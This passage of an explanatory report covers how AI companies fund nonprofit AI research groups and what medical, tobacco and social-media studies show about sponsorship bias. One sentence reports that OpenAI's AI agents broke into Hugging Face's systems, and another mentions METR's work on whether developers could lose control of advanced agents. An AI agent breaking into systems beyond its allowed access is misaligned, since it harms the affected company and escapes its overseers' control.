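# How commercial sponsorship of nonprofit AI research groups affects safety and data practices

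## What companies give nonprofit AI research groups, and what they can withhold

Nonprofit AI research groups are charities, institutes and associations that do AI research without owners who take profits. They publish training data, release models that outsiders can inspect, write tests, and check companies' claims about the safety of their products. Few could do this on small donations alone. Much of their money, computing and access comes from sponsors, meaning AI companies and the people or foundations whose wealth depends on one. Investors differ from sponsors because they get a stake in the profits. OpenAI moved to that model when it went from its nonprofit roots to a for-profit entity in 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

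The groups do four main jobs, and many do more than one. Dataset builders collect and clean the material that models learn from. EleutherAI, an institute of 15 full- and part-time staff that began as a chat server in 2020, built the Pile and later the Common Pile, an openly licensed training corpus. Open-model builders train models and give them away, usually as open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and modify. Osborne (2025), in *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, calls a model open only if its licence also permits study and redistribution. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, also publishes the training data, code and evaluation tools behind its models, as the technology news site GeekWire reported.

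Benchmark makers produce tests for comparing AI models. Each benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Safety evaluators such as METR study whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and whether anyone could detect and contain agent behavior that no human intended.

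### Why the groups accept help

The most obvious reason is cost. When Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 to work on larger models than the institute could afford, its board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary". Hilf said the board had to weigh whether keeping pace with the technology giants was the best use of philanthropic money. Researchers' salaries also constrain smaller projects. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the group competes with AI companies for the same researchers, and that their pay has risen so fast that fundraising limits how many people METR can hire (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*).

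Access is harder to replace than money because only the company can let outsiders use its unreleased models. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, gave US senators an example in a written statement (*EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*). Google worked with several academics on Baldur, a system for formal reasoning built on Google's mathematics model Minerva. Google released neither system, and the academics lost access to Baldur when the project ended. EleutherAI began work on an open reproduction of Minerva.

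Governments can supply computing power too. EleutherAI, the Canadian institute Mila and the German dataset builder LAION shared a grant of time on the US government's largest supercomputer. Biderman called the grant very much an exception.

### Gifts, grants and commissions

The recipient of an unrestricted gift decides how to spend the money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support that it received in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formed by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Company-linked foundations also make such gifts outside research. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 community nonprofits, which may use any company's AI tools or none.

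A sponsor that attaches no conditions to a gift can still decline to repeat it or change how it provides later funding. Ai2 used to get an overall annual budget and now has to submit proposals. Its largest funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation for which Paul Allen, the late Microsoft co-founder who started Ai2, left instructions. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the funding change contributed to a wave of departures, while the foundation maintained that Ai2's work and mission had not changed. Even if total funding never falls, a funder that judges proposals has a say over individual projects that it lacked when it funded the whole institute.

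Restricted grants specify in writing what the money is for. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres and $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath. The sponsor can add milestones, reports and rules on publication, and if it pays in instalments, it can stop between them. Some terms protect the researchers. OpenAI committed $2 million in November 2026 to a research network on AI and children, and the teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). OpenAI still set the general subject by choosing what to fund.

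Sponsors have the most control over work they commission, because they usually get rights over the product. OpenAI commissioned 300 mathematics problems from Epoch AI for FrontierMath and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that the group may test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. OpenAI can therefore withhold the research material as well as future orders.

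Epoch AI lists benchmark development among its paid services in *Work with our experts*, and its clients have included Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its partners. Before taking a job, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable, though the contracts may vary.

### Computing, model access and staff

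Non-cash support often comes with more conditions than a cheque. Google lends researchers its own AI chips, called TPUs, through a programme named TRC. In return, it expects them to share their results publicly, send detailed feedback on the chips and the programme, and follow Google's AI Principles. The duty to publish suits most nonprofits well, and the feedback is a modest return for the chips. Beyond these formal conditions, a group that has built its software and stored its data on one company's cloud must spend staff time to leave, and when the credits run out it has to find the money to continue or stop.

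Free use of models works in a similar way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers safety researchers credits for its API, the interface through which outside programs send requests to a model. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the credits are for topics the company considers high priority. Anthropic tells applicants to a sister programme for scientists that it excludes non-public models and grants no exemption from the usage policy. The programme's rules require recipients to take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic may study the transcripts and publish anonymised findings.

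Usage policies can matter a great deal to people who test safeguards, because a good test may look just like an attempt to get round the safeguard. Biderman told the senators that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who probe their models' limits. A company can do this in the middle of an experiment, without waiting for a grant period to end. Refusing company money therefore solves only part of the problem. METR takes none, but it uses large amounts of free model time, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the group's need for strong working relationships with companies affected how it designed the exercise.

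Companies also second staff to nonprofits, which means they keep paying employees who work for the group. A seconded employee brings skills that the group could not hire, and probably also the employer's habits and tools. The employer learns early what the group is doing and can recall the employee. In a related program, Claude Corps, Anthropic pledged $150 million in June 2026 to place early-career workers at nonprofits of all kinds and help them use AI.

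Companies can also hire away a nonprofit's own staff. At least ten former Ai2 people have joined Microsoft, by GeekWire's count, including Farhadi and the core of the team behind OLMo, Ai2's flagship open models.

### Gifts that depend on company shares

Company employees donate as individuals, but the company may influence how much they give. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a share donation programme. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which appeared after Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, reported that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. The news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the match would add roughly $53 billion. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into its own public-benefit fund.

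These sums are for all kinds of charity, and nobody yet knows how much will reach AI research. Their value also changes with the share price. The three pots together were worth about $156 billion at about $95 a share, but within days the price had fallen to $87.64 and the total to about $144 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The seven founders' separate promise to donate 80% of their equity is not legally binding, and the company's stock market filing describes it as revocable.

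Foundations can hold shares too. The OpenAI Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and the foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Even if such a foundation attaches no conditions to its grants, recipients know where the money comes from.

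The link is sometimes looser. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Coefficient Giving's history ties it to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so if that tie had any effect, it could as easily make Redwood too harsh on OpenAI as too lenient.

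### Google's grant to Ai2

On 4 November 2026 Ai2 announced a grant from Google. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, put it at about $5 million in cash plus $1.8 million in cloud credits. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, is providing the cash over three years, and Google's research division is adding technical support. Ai2 can spend the credits, a little over a quarter of the $6.8 million total, only on Google's cloud.

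The money will expand Ai2's climate team and pay for work on NeuralGCM+, an extension of Google's NeuralGCM. Google's model uses physical equations for the large movements of the atmosphere and AI for small processes such as cloud formation. Google has been developing it for forecasts of weeks to months. Ai2 wants projections over years to decades, which requires linking the atmosphere to a model of ocean and sea ice, adding more established physics, and testing how the system performs in climates warmer than any in its training data.

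Ai2 plans to release the models with documented workflows so that outsiders can train and adapt them. It also plans to make them run better on the GPUs that most laboratories have. This matters because if the models ran well only on Google's TPUs, an open release would steer users towards Google's cloud.

Few other terms are public. The announcement does not specify who owns the results, whether Google may see drafts, or what would allow it to end the grant early. The release is planned, but nothing published requires it.

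The grant probably gives Google little leverage over Ai2 as a whole. The cash averages about $1.7 million a year. Ai2 had roughly 200 people in March 2026 and leads a five-year project with $152 million from the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia, or about $30 million a year. The grant matters more to the climate team and has already affected its work. The team is now putting new effort into extending Google's model, NeuralGCM, alongside ACE, the family of climate models that Ai2 built itself. Ai2 has a scientific reason to do this, because models that learn only from historical data struggle with future climates and NeuralGCM's mixed design may do better. Outsiders cannot tell whether Ai2 would have made the same choice without the money.

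Google also offers Ai2's open models to its cloud customers through a partnership (Google Cloud, 2025). Google and Ai2 each gave $10 million to a cancer research alliance, according to a separate release from Google Cloud (2025). A dispute over one project could harm the others, though there is no sign of one.

### Conflict of interest and sponsorship bias

Ai2 now has a conflict of interest regarding NeuralGCM. A conflict of interest is a tie that creates a risk that a secondary interest will sway a judgement about research, whether or not it does. If Ai2 reports in 2028 that NeuralGCM+ predicts regional rainfall better than conventional models, readers would have a reason to check the comparison closely, but not yet a reason to think it wrong. A conflict can also arise without a sponsor. Epoch AI has a small financial interest in the industry it measures because it keeps part of its funds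 in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that the gains would come when its work matters most.

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of sponsored research to favour the sponsor more often than comparable research without that sponsor. A single contract is enough to establish a conflict of interest, but detecting sponsorship bias requires comparing many sponsored studies with a fair comparison group. That comparison does not identify which studies were biased. Proving influence in a particular case requires internal evidence, such as a draft with the sponsor's changes.

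Influence may leave no such evidence, because a group that hopes for another grant can drop the question most likely to annoy the funder without anyone at the company asking it to. Barnes named free model access and donations from AI companies' employees as conflicting incentives for METR, which has since stopped taking the donations. Neither the admission nor the policy change shows that any METR result was wrong.

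### One sponsor or several

A sponsor's influence over a group depends mainly on how much of the group's budget it could withdraw and how soon the group could replace that money. A group with a single sponsor has to consider that sponsor's reaction whenever it publishes something awkward, while a group with ten sponsors who pay equal shares can make up for losing one by cutting a tenth of its costs. METR tells donors that a wide range of independent givers keeps its evaluations trustworthy. Effective altruists, whose movement funds a good deal of AI safety work, saw one of their largest backers, Sam Bankman-Fried, go to prison for fraud. The head of a nonprofit in the movement told Pollard that they have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

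The French public institute Inria has supported the free machine-learning library scikit-learn since 2010, including by paying salaries. Since 2018 companies have been able to sponsor it formally by joining a consortium for €30,000, €50,000 or €100,000 a year, and in 2021 the French state announced a grant of €32 million, according to *Public-private funding models in open source software development* (2024). Fixed fees limit how much funding any one member can threaten to withdraw. They also openly buy influence, because each membership level brings a different degree of involvement in the technical and advisory committees.

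A long list of donors can mislead, though, because one donor may give most of the money. Epoch AI lists nine donors of $70,000 or more, and Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in published amounts, or 96%. Its true share of Epoch AI's income is lower, since the published amounts leave out smaller gifts, one grant with no published amount and all the paid work for companies.

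Having many sponsors also helps less when their fortunes rise and fall together. Stan argues that money for independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI now depends on what the AI companies are worth. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but that projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. A group funded by a hundred employees at several AI companies might find that most of them have less to give after one bad quarter for AI stocks. Public money, such as the French grant to scikit-learn, carries political risks but does not shrink every time those stocks fall.

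## How sponsorship biases results in medicine, tobacco and food research

Medicine is the easiest field to check for sponsorship bias because its trials follow a few standard designs and most reports declare who paid. Researchers can sort the trials by funder and compare the results, and they have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Fewer studies examine sponsorship bias in tobacco, food and chemical research, but that research is closer to AI safety testing in one respect, because companies often paid for studies of whether their own products did harm.

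### Drug and device studies

The main summary of sponsorship bias in medicine is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. It draws on 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

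Most of the findings are risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of one group that has some outcome, divided by the share of another group that has it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The "risk" here is the frequency of a result the sponsor would like.

| Outcome, sponsored against other studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
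| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Blinding was adequate | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Converting the ratio of 1.27 into a number of studies requires assuming how many studies without company money favour the product. If 50 of every 100 do, then about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do (50 × 1.27). The confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, is 59 to 69. If only 30 of the other studies are favourable, the sponsored figure is 38. Whatever the starting share, there would be about a fifth fewer favourable sponsored results if sponsored studies favoured the product only as often as the others.

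*Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, an earlier review of 30 drug studies, reports a much higher figure, an odds ratio of 4.05. This means that company-sponsored studies had about four times as many favourable results for each unfavourable one as other studies did. With the same starting share of 50 favourable studies in 100, sponsorship would raise the number to about 80, which is about 1.6 times as many rather than four times.

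Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality, on conclusions as low and on harms as very low. They searched only up to 2015, but *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for researchers planning trials, still relies on their figures.

Poor trial methods do not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment). A reader who checked only whether a trial was well run would miss the problem.

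More recent trials show a similar pattern, though the comparison is weaker. Of 600 heavily cited trials published after 2018, 68% had industry funding, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*. When companies paid the whole cost, 92% of trials favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% when others shared the cost (*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*). But doctors probably cite a trial more when a new treatment works, so a sample of heavily cited trials is likely to have a high percentage of favourable results.

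### Do companies simply test better drugs?

A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, and a company that spends this much will presumably pick a drug it expects to succeed. Sponsored trials would then have more favorable results even without bias. Pooling thousands of trials of different products cannot show whether the difference comes from bias or from the choice of drugs.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. For instance, Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor and tested it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. In trials of another antidepressant, paroxetine, that involved its maker, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% of those on a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage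 points. In the other paroxetine trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of two points.

In Oostrom's analysis of 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer had a tie to the trial than when the same drug was compared with the same rival in a trial without such a tie. Most of the evidence comes from antidepressants, and the effect for antipsychotics alone could not be distinguished from zero.

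Oostrom found that companies fund trials of more effective drugs and pick weaker competitors to test them against. Neither habit can explain the 49% difference, because it comes from comparing trials of the same pair of drugs. Timing could matter too, since companies test their drugs early, and a drug approved on lucky early results would look worse in later trials whoever paid for them. But allowing for the years since approval shrank the effect by less than a fifth. Adjusting for dose, trial length and recorded patient characteristics hardly changed it, although the data left out some things that might matter, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

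The best evidence against sponsorship bias comes from *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023). The paper combined eight studies that had compared commercially funded trials with others in the same meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of trials on one question). Across 2,725 trials, it found no clear difference. A planned further analysis separated the studies that had looked at funding alone from those that had looked at whether the funder could have influenced the trial. Funding alone made no clear difference, but trials with a high risk of influence exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average, with an interval from 3% to 21%. The researchers still want others to confirm this result.

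The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Oostrom's effect was largest, at 83%, in comparisons between trials sponsored by different companies. It was 39% in comparisons between company-funded trials and trials with no company money. Nejstgaard and colleagues sorted trials into commercial and non-commercial, which misses the rivalry between companies. A sponsor who only provides money also probably does less damage than one who helps run the research.

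### Passive smoking and food

A review article gives its authors more freedom than a trial does, because they choose which studies to discuss and how much weight to give them. *Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful, according to the BMJ news report *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding, and very few authors used a systematic method.

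The figure of 88 makes sense only as an odds ratio. If 10 in 100 independent reviews had called passive smoking harmless, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 91 in 100 industry-linked reviews had done so.

Companies backing a better product can't easily explain the results here, because all the reviews covered evidence on the same smoke. The comparison can't show whether the money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the harm.

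A smaller study of reviews on artificially sweetened drinks and weight found something similar. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 others (*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*). The risk ratio is 17.25, with a confidence interval of 2.34 to 127.29. The direction of the association is fairly clear, but its size is very uncertain because only four reviews were sponsored.

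For nutrition as a whole, the evidence is mixed. Chartres, Fabbri and Bero (2016), in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, screened 775 reports and found 12 that made a usable comparison. Eight of them, covering 340 studies, gave a risk ratio of 1.31 for conclusions that favoured the sponsor, with a confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.72, which just includes no difference. Two reports tested whether sponsored studies were more likely to reach statistically significant results, and neither found a link. One report found that company-sponsored studies of soft drinks reported smaller harmful effects on energy intake and body weight.

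The nutrition estimate of 1.31 is almost the same as Cochrane's 1.34 for the conclusions of drug and device studies, but it is much less certain because it comes from far fewer studies. It therefore doesn't show that food research is less affected by sponsorship than drug research.

### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A, a chemical in polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans, leaches into food and mimics the hormone oestrogen. Scientists have argued for decades about whether small doses do harm. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, counted 115 published studies of low doses in living animals, of which 94 reported significant effects.

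The public health blog Effect Measure (2005) quoted a comparison of the studies by funder. Effects were found in 94 of 104 government-funded studies but in none of the 11 industry-funded studies. If each industry study had had the same 90% likelihood of finding an effect, the probability that all 11 would miss it would be far below one in a billion, so chance can't account for the difference. In a later tally in *Science for Sale?*, 153 government-funded studies reported harm, while none of 13 industry studies did.

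Vom Saal and Hughes blamed the design of the experiments. Many of the studies that found no effect used a strain of rat unsuited to research on oestrogen. Some industry-funded studies also ignored their positive controls, which are animals given a substance already known to cause the effect. If those animals show no reaction, the experiment could not have detected harm from bisphenol A either, so its negative result means very little.

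The count warrants caution because vom Saal was a party to the dispute and had published his own low-dose experiments. A tally also gives a small, poorly reported study the same weight as a large one. *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* describes how the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed eight low-dose studies. All eight reported harm, and the agency dismissed seven, citing unclear methods, too few doses, too few animals or endpoints without much meaning.

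The choice of rat does not prove company influence either. When the US government later set up a joint programme with academic scientists to settle the matter, the same agency insisted on a type of rat known to be insensitive to oestrogen, according to EHN's *Exposed*. The argument continues. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) called for criteria for deciding which studies should count in a risk assessment.

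### How bias enters without fraud

A sponsor can affect a study before anyone designs it, by choosing the question. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how Coca-Cola paid for extensive research on how inactivity contributes to obesity, and how tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Inactivity and asbestos are harmful, but the research helped the sponsors by drawing attention to causes other than their products. In some fields, companies are involved in most of the research. Nestle (2025), in *Industry-funding analysis of the week*, reports that two thirds of 44 studies of red meat and heart risk had links to the meat industry.

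Sponsors can also make a new drug look better by comparing it with a weak competitor, or with a good one at too low a dose. The choice of patients can favor the sponsor too. In 1996 an analysis without industry funding found that the herb St John's wort helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial in people with major depression, which found that the herb did not work. Both findings could be correct, because they concern patients with different degrees of depression. Critics of the Pfizer trial objected that even the herb's strongest advocates had never expected it to help patients that ill.

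Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. They can follow patients for years to see who dies, or measure something that changes within weeks and hope it predicts survival. The quick measure is cheaper, but it may make the product look more effective than it is.

Researchers also make choices during the analysis, such as which patients to leave out and how strict a statistical test to use, and company staff are often involved. Offord reported in *Industry Partners Extensively Involved in Trials They Fund* that industry employees help design, conduct and report most industry-funded trials in leading journals. It is less clear how much it matters who analyses the data. Among the heavily cited trials, 93% of those analysed only by company analysts favoured the sponsor, compared with 87% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

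Selective publication may bias results more than any of this. Oostrom found that good results for a drug raised the odds of publication much more when the drug's maker was involved. Oostrom also looked for results from antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010 and found them for only 23%. If the full data likewise included only one in four of the trials actually run, the missing trials would account for about 90% of the sponsorship effect. Under a milder assumption, they would account for half. Both estimates are rough because they assume that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones Oostrom could find. Recorded differences in trial design explained only about 4% of the effect, though that estimate is also very uncertain.

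Finally, sponsorship may affect how a paper's conclusions are written. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others. If the two matched in 80 of every 100 other studies, they would match in about 66 of every 100 sponsored ones. The numbers in such a paper can be accurate while the summary, which is all that many readers look at, overstates the findings.

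### Industrial selection

All of these routes depend on someone's decision about a particular study. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) describe another route, which they call industrial selection. Companies fund researchers whose methods already suit them, and this shifts the results of the whole field without any researcher having to change anything.

The main case is a class of heart drugs. An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, comes before most heart attacks, so in the 1970s it seemed reasonable that suppressing arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, was wary of it. His group reserved treatment for high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether patients survived, which takes years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which they could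 measure within days or weeks.

Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, who both worked on heart-rhythm drugs. With the funding, both published more papers, and Morganroth gained seats on advisory panels and chaired a conference on how regulators should assess such drugs. Morganroth's views stayed the same after the funding, but Winkle's changed. After finding signs of deadly side effects, Winkle began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled the contracts. Regular heartbeat became the standard measure of whether the drugs worked, even for researchers with no company money. In 1989 a large randomised trial, with several industry-funded researchers among its leaders, showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

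Suppose 50 of every 100 patients survive without treatment and only 45 survive on a drug. Ten research groups each test the drug on 100 patients a year. Eight count survivors and each record the true 45 successes, while two count patients with regular heartbeats and each record 60. Together they report 480 successes in 1,000 patients, or 48%. This is below the 50% for untreated patients, so doctors rightly don't prescribe the drug.

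Now a company funds the two groups that count heartbeats, so that each can test 500 patients a year. Researchers across the field report 960 successes in 1,800 patients, or 53%. The drug now appears to work better than no treatment, even though nobody has altered a method or hidden a result. If new researchers learn their methods from existing groups in proportion to each group's output, the shift also reinforces itself, because the share who learn to count heartbeats rises from 20% to 56%.

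Holman and Bruner used a computer simulation to study how company funding affects a research community. The 20 simulated researchers shared their data, updated their beliefs correctly, and were programmed so that money could not sway them. Even so, the more the company spent, the less often the group settled on the better treatment. Company money did no harm when all the researchers started with the same method, because the company could not favor one method over another by choosing whom to fund.

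In the same study, adding a public funder made matters worse when the funder backed the most productive researchers, since company money had helped make them productive. It improved matters only when the funder ignored company-funded work in judging applicants.

The simulated company knows exactly how each researcher's method leans. No real company does, although it could learn a good deal by reading published papers carefully. A simulation can show only that selection can mislead a field, not how often it has. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adds that selection works well alongside selective sharing, because a company has more to pass on to policymakers when the honest literature contains more favourable results.

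### What carries over to AI research

Industrial selection probably carries over best to AI research. Holman and Bruner's conditions for it are a variety of methods, rewards for productive researchers and a sponsor who can choose whom to support. AI safety research meets all three. It has no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe, and groups with more computing and model access can publish more. By giving free model use to researchers on topics it considers high priority, Anthropic may unintentionally select in this way. The SPIRIT guideline counts free trial drugs, equipment and statistical help as financial support, and by the same logic free computing and model credits would count.

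Design choices in AI research can also closely resemble those that bias medical studies. A group can compare a sponsor's model with a weak rival, or put more effort into getting good answers from the sponsor's model. Just as a drug trial can measure heartbeats instead of deaths, an AI study can test whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in a single message, which takes an afternoon, when the concern is what happens over months of use.

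The effect sizes from these fields, such as the ratio of 1.27, do not carry over to AI benchmarks, because they come from quite different products, journals and regulators. Oostrom's method would also be hard to repeat in AI research. Prozac has been the same molecule since the 1980s, so trials by different sponsors have had decades to accumulate, while AI companies replace their models within months. Oostrom could also estimate the number of missing trials only because medical researchers have to register trials in advance, and AI research has no comparable list of abandoned evaluations.

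Access to evidence also differs. A rival company can buy a drug and test it, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies control the data outsiders would need to study their products, so a sponsor may also be the only source of evidence. Open-weight models are a large exception, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun a test on the same model, which is much cheaper than repeating a heart trial.

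It is also harder to know which result an AI sponsor wants. A drug company wants a trial to show that its drug works, while an AI company that pays for a safety evaluation may hope for a clean result but might also gain from an alarming one that makes its model look powerful, or from a hard test that its competitors fail. Anyone counting "favourable" results in AI research would first have to work out which results favour each sponsor.

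## What studies of AI and social media research have found about company funding

Most studies of company money in AI research count how many papers companies pay for or help write, how often other researchers cite those papers, and what the papers are about. They don't examine which results favour a sponsor. Studies of social media research have gone a little further on that question, and they are a close comparison because some of the same companies fund that research.

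### Company money at AI conferences

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, published up to 2022. They identified funders from the acknowledgements recorded in Scopus, a database of scientific papers. One person checked the more frequent funders by hand and marked any that were neither public nor nonprofit as industry. Software then searched the rarer funders for the same company names. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

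| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The typical industry-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the typical paper with public or nonprofit funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% of papers with public or nonprofit funding and 2% of those with no funding. These percentages are misleading because the citation threshold for high impact differed between groups. Each group's threshold was its h-index, the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each. An industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with public or nonprofit funding needed 893.

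Funding type also explains little of the variation in citations between papers. The correlation between the two was 0.133, so funding accounts for just under 2% of the variation (0.133 squared), not the 13.3% that the paper reports.

The title's claim that industry-funded work is more insular is also weak. Industry-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than average, but papers in the other two groups had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group. The references in industry-funded papers were also slightly newer, averaging 4.79 years old, about three months less than those in papers without funding.

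None of these figures measures bias. A paper may attract citations because the company paid for more computing, because it backed researchers who were already well known, or because the paper introduced a widely used tool, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. A company-funded paper that exposed a flaw in the company's own model would count the same as one that praised it. The citation figures suggest that if company-funded papers were biased, the bias would reach many readers.

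Acknowledgements are also incomplete because authors sometimes forget to list a funder. The database doesn't reliably record free computing, data and model access. A grant from a charitable foundation funded by a technology fortune would probably count as nonprofit money.

Company involvement looks much higher when studies count authors' affiliations instead of funding. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at 58,687 papers on language processing, the field behind today's chatbots. At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65% of them, and in more than a third of those from 2024. The shares were highest at two leading conferences, EMNLP (35%) and ACL (32%). Gnewuch and Ruas found industry funding in only 11% of language-processing papers from the same two conferences from 2018 to 2022. The periods differ, but most of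 the gap is probably due to the difference between counting affiliations and counting funding.

Bosten and Kleinberg treat any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but do not claim that the affiliation changed the research. They classify nonprofits as non-industry, so a paper written entirely by Ai2 staff with Google funding would count as having no conflict.

### Undisclosed ties in social media research

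In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched public records for authors' ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft instead of relying on the papers' own disclosures. They covered 295 articles on social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They counted funding, employment or an earlier paper written with a company employee as a tie if it fell within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

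The study found ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20% of all articles, so about three in five articles with ties left them out. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The 49% includes every article with at least one author who had a tie to a company, even if that company doesn't own the platform in question. The most common tie was an earlier collaboration, so the figure doesn't measure funding. Only 21% of authors had any tie. But the search also missed a great deal. When the researchers compared public records with the CVs of academics who had edited the articles, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics.

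Most company support went to a small number of researchers. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more of the articles almost always had a tie to a company. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies approaching researchers who were already famous.

Editors and reviewers had ties as well. An editor with a tie handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and 30% of the 82 reviewers who agreed to be named had a tie. From these figures, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This estimate is less reliable than the 49%, because it depends on anonymous reviewers resembling the few who were named. The researchers also kept their data private to protect the individuals in it, which makes the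 matches hard for others to check. They disclosed ties of their own, including Microsoft funding for a university centre that two of them belong to.

### Significance thresholds for benefits and harms

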